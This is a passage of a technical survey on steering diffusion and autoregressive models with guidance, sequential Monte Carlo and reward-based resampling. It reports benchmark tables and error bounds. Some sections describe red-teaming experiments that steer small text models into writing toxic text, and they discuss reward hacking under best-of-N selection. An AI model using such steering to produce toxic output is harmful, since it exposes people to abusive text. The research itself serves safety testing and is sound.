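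In each cell below, the first number is the F1 score of the species guesses, where 1 is perfect. The second is the other classifier's AUROC, where 0.5 means it separates generated DNA from real DNA no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.87 / 0.53 | 0.81 / 0.90 | 0.74 / 0.97 |
| Masked diffusion | 0.88 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.78 / 0.93 |
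| Uniform-state diffusion | 0.91 / 0.52 | 0.93 / 0.61 | 0.94 / 0.87 |

Without guidance (the γ = 1 column), the models perform similarly. Guidance made the autoregressive model worse on both measures. It raised the uniform-state model's species score by only three points, and at γ = 3 that model's sequences had become easy to tell from real DNA. The paper's text describes its metrics as improving with γ, which is true only of the species score. So the gap at γ = 3 comes mostly from the autoregressive model getting worse, and much less from diffusion improving. The diffusion models needed far fewer runs of the network, with 512 denoising steps against the autoregressive model's 32,768 tokens.

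The molecule models learned from 133,000 small molecules written as strings of characters, in which an unclosed bracket or ring makes the string invalid. The goal was to raise either a drug-likeness score between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.47 in the training data, or the number of rings, which averaged 1.74. Each method produced 1,024 strings, and the paper reports the best setting that yielded at least 50 novel molecules. FUDGE is the left-to-right version of classifier guidance.

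| | Drug-likeness: valid | Novel | Mean score | Rings: valid | Novel | Mean count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Classifier-free guidance* | | | | | | |
| Autoregressive | 946 | 79 | 0.60 | 441 | 78 | 4.83 |
| Masked diffusion | 317 | 96 | 0.60 | 90 | 60 | 5.26 |
| Uniform-state diffusion | 1,014 | 64 | 0.62 | 998 | 216 | 4.88 |
| *Classifier guidance* | | | | | | |
| Autoregressive (FUDGE) | 924 | 53 | 0.61 | 281 | 104 | 4.89 |
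| Masked diffusion | 418 | 117 | 0.58 | 113 | 86 | 4.75 |
| Uniform-state diffusion | 995 | 64 | 0.61 | 897 | 432 | 4.84 |

The autoregressive and uniform-state models perform about equally on drug-likeness. Uniform-state diffusion does clearly better on rings. With classifier guidance, it found four times as many novel molecules as the autoregressive model with FUDGE, at nearly the same ring count. A ring needs matching marks at two places in the string, so being able to repair one mark after placing the other probably helps. Masked diffusion, which can't make such repairs, produced the fewest valid strings. Revision therefore seems to help guidance here, while denoising without revision did worse than generating left to right.

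The image results complicate this. With 1,000 sampling steps on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, guidance lowered the masked model's Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how far generated images are from real ones) from 33.8 to 15.6, but the uniform-state model's only from 33.7 to 23.2. With conditional sampling at γ = 1 and only 128 steps, the masked model did much worse, scoring 64.1 against the uniform-state model's 30.5. Revision may therefore matter most when the sampler has to fill many positions at once.

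None of these guidance tests involved ordinary language, and the results may not carry over to it. The DNA and molecule models had vocabularies of 12 and 40 tokens, and at that size uniform-state diffusion predicts the data about as well as masked diffusion does. On a standard set of news sentences with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, its perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better) was at most 31.3, compared with at most 27.0 for masked diffusion and 22.3 for an autoregressive model. A text developer who chooses uniform noise to gain control may therefore start from a weaker model.

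### Guided autoregressive language models

For ordinary language, the best-known results come from autoregressive models. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023) treated the prompt as the condition and applied classifier-free guidance to GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. Guidance raised scores in question answering, reasoning, code generation and translation. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, a guided 7-billion-parameter LLaMA beat Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Human judges preferred an assistant's guided answers 75 per cent of the time on prompts with demanding requirements for form or content. Guidance also brought further gains when combined with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

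Sanchez and colleagues estimate that guidance improves a model overall about as much as doubling its parameters would. Guidance needs two predictions per token, so it takes about as much computation as the larger model and mainly saves memory.

These results are hard to reconcile with those from the autoregressive DNA model, which got worse at the first increase in γ. Length may explain part of the difference. A benchmark answer takes between a few and a few hundred guided draws, while a DNA sequence takes 32,768, and every distorted draw becomes context for the next. Guidance also serves a different purpose in the two settings. A DNA model gets one label for the whole sequence, whereas a prompt contains the question itself, so guidance can help a lot when a small language model drifts away from its prompt. Because the two groups shared no task, their results can't show whether denoising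 makes language easier to guide, but they do show that guidance can be useful in left-to-right generation.

### What strong guidance does to the distribution

Classifier-free guidance seems to target the tilted distribution, p(x | c)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ), and Kuleshov and colleagues describe it as sampling from exactly that. The proof by He and colleagues that this fails for two tokens also says by how much. For a phrase with first word a and second word b, masked diffusion with guidance on the rates samples

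target(a, b) · (1/C_a + 1/D_b) / constant

The guided weight of a word or phrase is p(· | c)^γ · p(·)^(1−γ). C_a is the total guided weight of all phrases that begin with the word a, divided by the guided weight of a. D_b is the same ratio for phrases that end in the word b. If guiding single words were equivalent to guiding whole phrases, C would be the same for every word, and so would D, and the correction would cancel out.

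In the earlier example, the condition raised "red wine" from 0.25 to 0.5, ruled out "red ale" and left "pale wine" and "pale ale" at 0.25. At γ = 2, C is 2 for "red" and D is 1.11 for "wine", and the constant is 1.5. The correction is therefore 0.93, which lowers the probability of "red wine" from 0.67 to 0.62. The same calculation for other strengths, next to what an autoregressive model would do:

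| Probability of "red wine" | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Masked diffusion | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Autoregressive | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The autoregressive model stays at 0.50 because it samples "red" or "pale" before the noun. If the noun came first, it would overshoot, with 0.72 and 0.93. Masked diffusion comes closer because it varies which word it fills first, so the errors partly cancel. This is a modest argument for denoising, and it applies only to samplers that fill positions in varying order. Resampling whole candidates can correct some of the remaining error.

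A second consequence matters more for what users see. Some phrases belong entirely to the desired class even though their words do not. "Noble rot", a fungus that sweetens wine grapes, might appear only in texts about wine, while "noble" and "rot" each appear in other texts too. The tilted distribution treats it like any other phrase found only in wine texts. The sampler of He and colleagues does not. For such phrases it multiplies the ordinary conditional probability by a factor proportional to

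r₁^(γ−1) + r₂^(γ−1)

where r₁ and r₂ are the shares of each word's occurrences that come from wine texts. For "Château Margaux", with both words exclusive to wine, the sum is 2 at any strength. If half the uses of "noble" and half the uses of "rot" come from wine texts, the sum for "noble rot" is 0.5 at γ = 3. Guidance has then made it four times rarer relative to "Château Margaux", although both phrases are equally good evidence of the topic. As γ grows further, its share goes to zero.

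Strong guidance therefore favours words that strongly indicate the class and drops outputs that meet the condition in ordinary words. This is one way guidance can reduce diversity. It would also produce sequences that a classifier assigns to the right class but that look wrong beside real ones, which is the pattern in the DNA table.

Some of the damage comes from the sampler and can be avoided. The rate at which masks disappear grows exponentially with γ, and when He and colleagues simulated the process in 50 steps, the results stopped following the theory at high strengths. Rojas and colleagues tested their correction, which removes this speed-up, on ImageNet photographs. They measured precision (the share of generated images that look real) and recall (the share of the real images' variety that the model covers). Under the two older formulas, precision fell as guidance increased. With the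 correction, precision rose at moderate strengths and recall stayed about the same. At high strengths, all three methods got worse.

### Early or late

Guidance can hurt as well as help, so it might be better to use it for only part of the generation. Two studies of masked diffusion give seemingly opposite advice on which part.

Rojas and colleagues recommend weak guidance early and strong guidance in the middle and late steps. Their theory covers two-token texts generated in three phases, each with its own guidance strength. If the phases are equally long, the two tokens appear in different phases two-thirds of the time. In those cases the result mostly resembles the distribution for the later strength, because the second token is chosen given the first. In tests on ImageNet, increasing the strength linearly to its full value improved the Fréchet inception distance, while schedules that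 decreased the strength over time consistently worsened it. They did not test schedules on text.

In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) asked when a developer can switch guidance off during text generation. They gave LLaDA 200 prompts for each of 13 kinds of task, such as using certain keywords, hitting a length or keeping to a sentiment. LLaDA generated 64-token answers in 64 steps at γ = 3. They ran each prompt several times, switching guidance off at a different point each time, between 5 and 60 per cent of the way through. The "commitment horizon" is the earliest point after which switching off never lowers final success by more than a set tolerance.

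The median horizon came between 16 and 42 per cent of the way through generation, depending on the task, excluding one task that the model almost always failed. At that point, 70 per cent of positions were still blank for keywords, 78 per cent for length and 55 per cent for sentiment. Switching guidance off at each prompt's horizon lowered success by less than three points, if at all, on each of the 13 tasks. For sentiment, it raised success from 67 to 71 per cent, so the late guidance had been reducing success.

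Results varied a lot between prompts within the same task. Some prompts succeeded without guidance, some needed it, some failed either way, and some did worse with it. The type of task explained only about a tenth of the variation in the horizon. Up to half the prompts in a task had no safe switch point by the 60 per cent mark, except in the one task where nearly every attempt failed, where none of the prompts had one.

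Zhou and colleagues explain the pattern with the probability q that an unfinished text will end up meeting the constraint if the model completes it without guidance. For a small amount of guidance, one guided step changes the expected value of q by about

(γ − 1) · Cov(δ, q)

δ measures how strongly guidance favours each possible next state. It is the difference between the state's log-probability with the prompt and without it, and the covariance is taken over all possible next states. Suppose two next words are equally likely, and the text will succeed with probability 0.8 after one and 0.4 after the other. Guidance raises the probability of success if it favours the first word and lowers it if it favours the second. If the text will succeed with probability 0.6 after either word, guidance can't change the probability of success. Once the text so far has settled whether it will succeed,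 most choices of next word don't affect success, and continued guidance only distorts the wording.

The two studies give conflicting advice to a developer who works with text, because a rising schedule would weaken guidance in the steps where Zhou and colleagues found it useful. Their findings are still compatible, because they measured different things. The Fréchet inception distance compares whole collections of images and penalises missing variety, so it worsens if strong early guidance pushes every sample towards the same few typical images. Constraint success is measured on each text separately, so a model that wrote the same correct sentence for every seed would get a perfect score.

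Weak guidance is also defined differently in the two studies. According to the formulas in the paper by Rojas and colleagues, the ramps start or end at γ = 0, where the model ignores the class altogether. Zhou and colleagues fall back to γ = 1, where the model still follows the prompt. A falling ramp that ends by ignoring the class would probably do badly whether or not early guidance helps. For text constraints, the August 2026 study is better evidence because it measured them directly, though it covers only one main model and short answers.

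It also tested whether guided text that had gone wrong could be repaired. On 396 prompts, reopening three committed positions and resuming guidance raised success from about 20 per cent to between 26 and 41 per cent, depending on when the positions were reopened and how they were chosen. Choosing them by the model's own confidence, which requires no extra computation, worked about as well as a computationally intensive search. Part of the gain may come from having a second try, but, like the molecule results, it suggests that guidance is more effective when the model can revise what it has already written.

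### What guidance costs

Classifier-free guidance needs two predictions per step, so 64 denoising steps take 128 runs of the network. Switching guidance off early saves some of these runs. Zhou and colleagues measured the saving on 905 prompts for which they had found a horizon. The perplexity scores come from GPT-2, and lower scores mean more fluent text.

| | Success | Perplexity | Network runs |
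|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance throughout, one token per step | 0.83 | 123 | 128 |
| Off after the horizon, one token per step | 0.82 | 85 | 84 |
| Guidance throughout, eight tokens per step | 0.77 | 272 | 16 |
| Off after the horizon, eight tokens per step | 0.80 | 153 | 46 |

Switching guidance off partway cuts a third of the runs when the model commits one token at a time, and the text becomes more fluent. But a developer who mainly wants speed does better by keeping guidance on and committing eight tokens per step, although this lowers the success rate by six points and makes the text much less fluent. The method in the last row takes 46 runs because the model still writes the guided part one token at a time. Finding the horizon also takes many trial completions per prompt. A small predictor that uses the model's confidence can replace these trials, but it did no better than chance on kinds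 of task it had not seen in training.

Guidance can add less time than the number of runs suggests. When a server handles a single request, the chip spends most of its time loading the model's weights, so a second prediction in the same run adds little. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) packed both predictions into one run and measured an overhead below 5 per cent. Autoregressive models can do the same. A busy server has no spare capacity, so guidance should take close to double the processing time there.

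### Guidance in current large models

Most large text diffusion models don't use guidance by default. The survey by Kuleshov and colleagues does not list guidance among the components of LLaDA, Nemotron Diffusion or DiffusionGemma. It does mention Nucleotide Transformer, a family of DNA models with up to billions of parameters, which combines classifier-free guidance with remasking.

The big exception is Sigma, which NVIDIA released in October 2026 in sizes of 3 and 8 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues call guidance essential for its reasoning and coding. Sigma is a continuous diffusion model that denoises blocks of 32 tokens. It represents each token as a vector of 16 numbers, so it can use the guidance formula for images, with vectors in place of pixels.

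The condition is everything before the current block, both the prompt and the answer so far. For the prediction without context, the network receives only the noisy block. This needed no special training, because many training sequences began in the middle of a document and the network had learned to predict a first block without preceding text.

Sigma combines guidance with a "score temperature", which sharpens the prediction by pushing it further away from the noisy input. Using both worked better than using either alone, and markedly better than using neither. Adding log-probabilities, the usual formula for text, also helped, but less, even though there is better reason to think it targets the tilted distribution.

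With γ = 3 and 256 steps per 32-token block, the 8-billion-parameter Sigma averaged 71.2 on six maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 70.2 for Nemotron Diffusion and 69.8 for the autoregressive model from which Sigma started. These margins are small, given that 256 steps per block requires about eight times as many network runs as generating the tokens left to right. With 32 steps per block, Sigma averaged 70.2.

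This use of guidance is closer to that of Sanchez and colleagues than to the molecule experiments. It makes the model attend more closely to its context, which leads to more correct answers rather than outputs with a chosen property. The nearest thing to a test of control in the Sigma paper is the instruction-following test IFEval, where the results were mixed. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 73.3 with guided denoising and 70.7 left to right, while a variant without one of the training refinements scored 70.1 with guided denoising and 73.6 left to right.

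*Reasoning with Continuous Latent Diffusion* (2026) also applies guidance to reasoning, on a smaller scale than Sigma. It introduces CEDR, which refines all positions of a solution together and adapts a reinforcement learning method to work with a learned form of guidance. The gains were clearest in maths.

Even in Sigma, though, only the slow version needs guidance. Yang and colleagues also trained a faster copy to reproduce the slow model's output in a few steps. It uses neither guidance nor score temperature, and with 8 network runs per block it matches the guided 256-step sampler on grade-school maths and on HumanEval, a coding test. Training has built the effect of guidance into the copy's weights. This suits a developer who always wants the same guidance strength, but varying the strength between requests still requires the two predictions.

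## Steering towards a score by resampling candidates

Guidance works with a condition that the model accepts as input, or with a classifier that can judge unfinished outputs. Many useful scorers return only a single number for a finished output, not a score for each possible next token. Examples include a reward model (a network trained on human preferences), a toxicity classifier built for finished comments, and a program that runs generated code and counts the tests it passes. A developer can still steer with such a scorer by generating several candidates, scoring them and keeping the better ones.

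### The target and best-of-N sampling

Let r(x) be the score of a finished output x. The usual goal is to sample from

p(x) · exp(λ r(x)) / Z

Here λ is the steering strength and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0, the target distribution is the model's own. At λ = 10, a common setting, if one output scores 0.1 points higher than another, steering multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by 2.7. A one-point lead multiplies it by 22,000. If r(x) is the log-probability that a classifier gives to a condition, the target is the same as that of classifier guidance with γ = λ. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* that, of all distributions that reach a given average score, this target stays closest to the original model.

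The simplest method is best-of-N sampling, which generates N outputs independently and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no access to the sampler, so it also works with commercial models available only through an interface. It works poorly when the desired property is rare. If 0.3 per cent of a model's outputs have the property, the chance that at least one of eight candidates has it is 1 − 0.997⁸, or 2.4 per cent. The method also generates every candidate in full, including those that had no chance of a high score by the halfway point.

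### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo moves the selection into the generation process. Papers call the candidates "particles". The algorithm has four steps:

1. **Propose.** Let the model continue each of the N candidates for a while.
2. **Weight.** Score each unfinished candidate and give it the weight exp(λ · (score now − score at the last check)).
3. **Resample.** Draw N candidates from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights. Good candidates get copied and bad ones disappear.
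4. **Repeat** until the outputs are complete, then return the one with the highest score or draw one at random.

Suppose a diffusion model is writing four hotel reviews, the score is the log of a classifier's probability that the review is positive, and λ = 1. The weight is then the classifier's new probability divided by its old one. At the first check the classifier gives A 0.1, B 0.6, C 0.2 and D 0.1. All four started from the same blank page, so the old probability is the same for each and cancels out. Each draw picks B with a chance of 60 per cent. Say the four draws yield B twice, C and D, so that A is gone. The model continues all four, with different random choices for the two copies of B, and the classifier scores them again:

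| | First check | Second check | Weight | Chance in each new draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, first copy | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 30% |
| B, second copy | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 40% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 20% |

The first copy of B has the highest score, but C has the highest weight. B already received an extra copy for its earlier score of 0.6, so weighting it by the full 0.9 would count that evidence twice. Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, point out that a 2025 tutorial on steering diffusion models left out the division by the earlier score. The tutorial's algorithm misses the target even with unlimited candidates, and in their tests the scores failed to rise during generation.

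The division makes the weights along a candidate's history multiply to exp(λ r(x)), up to a constant, whatever the intermediate scores were. The outputs therefore approach the target distribution as N grows, even if these scores are poor. Poor scores do increase the number of candidates needed, which matters a great deal when N is four or eight. Sequential Monte Carlo can also correct the distortions that format rules cause in left-to-right decoding.

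### What the scorer reads halfway through

The ideal intermediate score is 1/λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(λ r(x)) over all the ways the model might finish the output. For autoregressive models, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, call this average the optimal "twist". It is also known as a value function because it measures how good a prefix is, based on its likely endings.

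A scorer of finished texts is a poor guide to how an unfinished text will score once complete. For example, a sentiment classifier would probably rate "I expected to hate this novel" as negative, although most book reviews that open this way go on to praise the book. Left-to-right decoding therefore needs another way to estimate the final score from a prefix. One option is to sample trial continuations, but with 100 tokens still to write, each trial takes 100 runs of the network. Another is to train a value function. Zhao and colleagues train theirs so that the prefixes it favours are distributed like those of texts from the target distribution. Each training update raises the value of prefixes drawn from the target and lowers the value of prefixes drawn from the model steered by the current value function. The prefix classifier in FUDGE is also a value function, and value functions are used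 as safety filters too. Changing the scorer requires training a new value function.

A diffusion model avoids much of this work because each denoising step produces a complete draft that an ordinary scorer can evaluate. For text, the sampler can approximate the ideal value by drawing several drafts from one prediction and averaging their exponentiated scores. Text drafts are imperfect because the prediction is factorized, so their words may not fit together. Image drafts are also imperfect, because each is the average of all clean images compatible with the noise, and that average is blurry in the early steps.

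### Feynman-Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, apply sequential Monte Carlo to such drafts under the name Feynman-Kac steering, after a formula from probability theory. Their hardest test for text comes from red-teaming, the deliberate search for a model's harmful outputs before release. The task was to make MDLM, a masked diffusion model with 170 million parameters, write toxic text, which it rarely does unprompted. A second classifier that played no part in the steering also judged the results:

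| | Toxic, according to the steering classifier | Toxic, according to the held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Best of 8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| Feynman-Kac, 4 candidates | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| Feynman-Kac, 8 candidates | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| Feynman-Kac, 8 candidates, more drafts per score | 64.7% | 51.7% |

The method also beat gradient guidance on SSD-LM, a continuous text diffusion model. With eight candidates, the held-out classifier found 29.7 per cent of its texts toxic, against 22.6 per cent for guidance, and its text was much more fluent, with a perplexity of 23.9 instead of 40.3. Its lead over best-of-N was smaller for properties that are already common. When the score was a classifier's judgement of grammatical acceptability, four candidates raised MDLM's share of acceptable texts from 28.9 to 69.8 per cent, compared with 59.4 per cent for best-of-4 and 73.1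 per cent for best-of-8.

For images, Singhal and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion models with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human preferences for pictures. They used four candidates and resampled at a few points over 100 denoising steps. They evaluated the results with GenEval, which checks whether an image contains the objects, counts, colours and positions specified in the prompt. With steering, a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 62.9 per cent and took less time than a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion parameters, which scored 58.1. Best-of-4 on the small model also beat the larger model, scoring 61.7.

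Two later papers repeated the comparison with best-of-4 while testing methods of their own. One is by Gourabathina and colleagues, the other by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. GenEval scores in per cent:

| Experiment | One image | Best of 4 | Feynman-Kac, 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
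| Singhal and colleagues, SD 1.4 | 44.1 | 54.6 | 54.9 |
| Singhal and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 44.8 | 52.4 | 54.6 |
| Singhal and colleagues, SDXL | 55.7 | 63.5 | 64.9 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, SD 1.4 | 45.3 | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Gourabathina and colleagues, SDXL | 54.0 | 63.0 | 61.4 |
| Wang and colleagues, SD 1.5 | 42.8 | 59.9 | 55.3 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from having four images to choose from. Resampling during generation added 0.3 to 2.2 points in the original experiments and lowered the score by 0.9 to 4.6 points in the other two. The toxicity results are much stronger, probably because toxic text is rare. Eight independent texts seldom include a toxic one, so there is usually nothing toxic to select at the end, whereas resampling can build on partial progress. When almost half of all images already match their prompts, four independent attempts are a strong baseline,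 and replacing some of them with copies of others can make the result worse.

### How early drafts mislead

Gourabathina and colleagues measured how much an early draft reveals. They generated eight images per prompt without any resampling, ranked them by the scores of their drafts at various steps, and counted how many of the images that eventually succeeded were in the top four. Ranking at random would put 50 per cent there. They compared the usual draft, predicted in a single step, with a "preview" for which the model runs eight coarse denoising steps to the end:

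| Denoising step, out of 100 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step draft | 53.7% | 60.0% | 65.4% | 67.9% |
| Eight-step preview | 62.2% | 63.7% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

At step 10, ranking candidates by their single-step drafts is barely better than chance, so resampling there discards good candidates almost as often as bad ones. The share of successful candidates ranked in the top four never rises far above two-thirds, partly because some prompts had more than four successes and partly because ImageReward and GenEval measure slightly different things.

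A wrong decision is also hard to undo, because discarded candidates can't be recovered and the survivors are closely related. With four candidates and a fixed strength of 10, an average of only 1.17 of the four starting points still had descendants at the end, so the final choice was mostly between variations on one image.

TrailMix, proposed by Gourabathina and colleagues, scores previews instead of single-step drafts and resamples at only two points. It also adapts the steering strength λ to the prompt, choosing at each check the smallest value that raises the weighted average score to a set target. If the previews already score well enough, λ is 0 at the first check and the sampler draws without regard to score. With this rule, an average of 1.95 of the four starting points survived. On SDXL, TrailMix with four candidates scored 69.4 on GenEval, about the same as best-of-8 at 69.2, using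 928 network runs instead of 1,600. On prompts that combine several unusual objects, it scored 69.0, against 62.7 for both best-of-4 and best-of-8. With only two candidates and the older SD 1.4, it did worse on GenEval than picking the better of two images.

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) is a search method that uses the scores of completed images, rather than drafts, to decide which branch to explore next. The paper notes that the scores in sequential Monte Carlo usually only approximate the value function. In tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, though, the search did no better than best-of-4 overall, scoring 63.4 against 63.0 on SDXL and 52.2 against 53.9 on SD 1.4.

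### Better proposals

In the plain algorithm, the model proposes the next state without regard to the score, and resampling can only remove bad proposals afterwards. Nested sequential Monte Carlo, which Yadala Chanchu and colleagues adapted to text diffusion in August 2026, also uses the score to choose the proposal. Each of the N candidates draws M possible next states. The scorer rates drafts for all of them, and the candidate moves to one of the M states, drawn in proportion to their weights. The sampler then uses the average of the M weights as the candidate's weight when it resamples. A "fully adapted" version makes the M draws before resampling, so that copies of a strong candidate can go to different next states.

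They tested this on MDLM with the same toxicity task. With N = 4 and M = 8, the share of toxic texts was 2 per cent for best-of-N, 25 per cent for the plain algorithm, 39 per cent for the nested one and 40 per cent for the fully adapted one. When the aim was fluent text, perplexity fell from 55.5 with best-of-N to 49.0 with the plain algorithm and 42.3 with the nested one. Doubling N to 8 helped most, raising the nested method's share of toxic texts to 70 per cent. Increasing M beyond 8 or 16 gave no further improvement.

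According to the paper, the nested methods need no more runs of the diffusion model than the plain one, because the extra next states come from probabilities the model has already computed. However, the scorer must evaluate many more drafts. With M = 8 and four drafts per state, it evaluates up to 32 drafts per candidate at every step. This is practical with a small classifier, but with a large reward model, scoring could easily take more compute than generation.

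The gains also shrink as the scored text gets longer. These are the shares of toxic texts with N = 8:

| Tokens that the classifier scores | Plain | Nested | Fully adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 70% | 68% |
| 100 | 40% | 50% | 51% |
| 300 | 29% | 30% | 47% |

All three methods depend on a draft to predict how the text will turn out, and drafts of long texts are less reliable predictors. Each configuration was tested on about 150 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the drop when length increases from 50 to 300 tokens is far larger. No one has yet shown comparable gains on a diffusion model the size of LLaDA, let alone on answers of a thousand tokens.

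Wang and colleagues learn a value function for the diffusion model. They train a small network that adds a bias to the model's token probabilities, and retrain it after each round on the trajectories that scored well. After three rounds of 16 candidates, MDLM's text had a perplexity of 29.8, compared with 36.7 for Feynman-Kac steering with 48 candidates. The text was somewhat more repetitive. The method is also less convenient than inference-time control without training, because someone has to train the small network for each new score.

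### How good the intermediate scores must be

All practical value functions contain errors, so they may not help over hundreds of steps. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, work out when such functions help autoregressive models that write T steps, such as the sentences of a solution. Under a perfect value function, the value of a prefix equals the average value of its continuations one step later. The Bellman error ε measures how far a value function departs from this equality. If a prefix has a value of 0.50 and its continuations average 0.55, the values differ by a factor of 1.1, so ε is at least 0.1.

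Zhu and Lu prove that in the worst case every method needs computing time that grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3), where ε is the value function's relative error per step and T is the number of steps. For 100 steps, this factor is about 2 at ε = 0.01, 575 at ε = 0.1, and more than 500 billion at ε = 0.5. An error of 1% per step therefore adds little computing time, but an error of 50% makes the value function practically useless for a long text. If the error shrinks in proportion to 1/T, sequential Monte Carlo needs time that grows only polynomially in T. The exponential growth would also explain why nested steering weakens on long texts, although the theorem does not cover diffusion models.

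The proof guarantees success only with far more candidates than are practical. Suppose the value can at most double or halve in one step, ε is 0.01, and the result may differ from the target by up to 10 per cent in the probability of any event. For 100 steps, the formula gives about 12 million candidates. The formula is useful for showing how the required number grows, but the number to use in practice still has to be found by experiment.

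According to the same paper, methods such as FUDGE that steer a single text can accumulate errors of up to 2Tε, and using more computation on that text doesn't reduce them. Resampling among many candidates reduces these errors, as does a Metropolis-Hastings correction, which generates further complete texts and accepts or rejects each by a rule that cancels the bias.

### When the scorer itself is wrong

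These theorems treat the final score as the goal, so they cover a value function that misjudges prefixes but not a reward model that gives high scores to bad finished answers. With such a reward model, better sampling makes the answers worse. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but gets the highest score. Best-of-N will pick such an answer whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time with four candidates and 40 per cent of the time with 512. Researchers call this over-optimization or reward hacking.

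Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured how accuracy changes with the number of candidates, using the 3-billion-parameter autoregressive model Llama 3.2 and an open reward model. Accuracy first rose as candidates were added, then fell. On GSM8K it peaked at 79.3 per cent and fell to 71.5 per cent with 512 candidates. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that this rise and fall is unavoidable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-N, and recommends stopping near the peak. Its algorithm, HedgeTune, searches for the best number of candidates or the best selection strength. A related method samples a candidate with a probability that rises with its score, instead of always taking the top one.

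Yu and colleagues change the score instead. They train a small network on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features. Its prediction error is small for ordinary answers and large for odd ones, on which the reward model is least reliable, so they subtract the error from the score. They trained this penalty on GSM8K questions only, then tested it on two other sets as well. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at 512 candidates, in per cent:

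| Candidates chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The penalty removes most of the decline on GSM8K. The last row is more troubling for reward models because, on the two unfamiliar sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. Earlier work instead kept the whole distribution of selected answers close to the model's own. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it holds back unusual answers that are correct as well as those that exploit the scorer.

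Resampling in diffusion models shows the same pattern. In the nested experiments with the fully adapted method, the steering classifier classified 74 per cent of samples as toxic at M = 16 and 71 per cent at M = 32, while the held-out classifier's figure fell from 66 to 51 per cent. Wang and colleagues' learned method had the highest ImageReward score of all the methods they tried on SD 1.5, 0.98 against 0.95 for best-of-8, but satisfied fewer GenEval prompts, 60 per cent against 67. When Gourabathina and colleagues raised TrailMix's target score by half, results fell on all three of their benchmarks.

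Several methods for diffusion models try to prevent this. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) lists DAS, a sampler that regularizes against over-optimization. The paper's own method takes the reward signal from a pair of already trained models instead of a separate scorer. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses no scorer and weights candidates by the model's confidence in the tokens it has committed. This method has no outside score to exploit, but it can't steer towards a property such as politeness. It can also favor wrong candidates when the model's confidence is misplaced, as Asaria and colleagues found it to be in DiffusionGemma's recall of facts.

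A penalty on unusual outputs is also counterproductive when the target is itself unusual. If someone is searching for the three texts in a thousand that are toxic, the penalty lowers the scores of the texts they want. A better safeguard in such cases is a separate scorer that isn't used for selection. If its score stops improving while the steering score keeps rising, adding candidates or steering strength no longer helps.

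## Filling gaps in a given text

Sometimes the condition is itself a piece of text. Infilling means writing the missing middle of a text whose beginning (the prefix) and end (the suffix) already exist. A programmer may want to replace one line of a function so that it works with the code below it as well as the code above, and an editor may need a sentence that joins two finished paragraphs. By Bayes' rule, the target is

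p(middle | prefix, suffix) ∝ p(middle | prefix) · p(suffix | prefix, middle)

An autoregressive model can compute both the probability of a finished middle given the prefix and the probability of the suffix given the prefix and that middle. While generating the middle, it can compute only the first, so an unmodified model generates the middle without taking the suffix into account. It can generate many middles and keep the one that makes the suffix most likely, but few of them will lead into the suffix by chance.

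A masked diffusion model doesn't need this workaround. The sampler lays out the prefix, a row of masks and the suffix, then runs the usual denoising loop. The network was trained on texts with masks in random places, so it can treat a gap in the middle like any other pattern of masks. The last step of the shop example, "It opens at ▢ ▢ morning", was an infilling problem of this kind.

When a model's noise can alter any token, the sampler must also restore the fixed text after every step. Peng, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps*, do this with PlaidQ, a small continuous diffusion model. They trained it only to continue a given beginning, but it can also fill gaps when given clean text on both sides.

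### Moving the middle to the end

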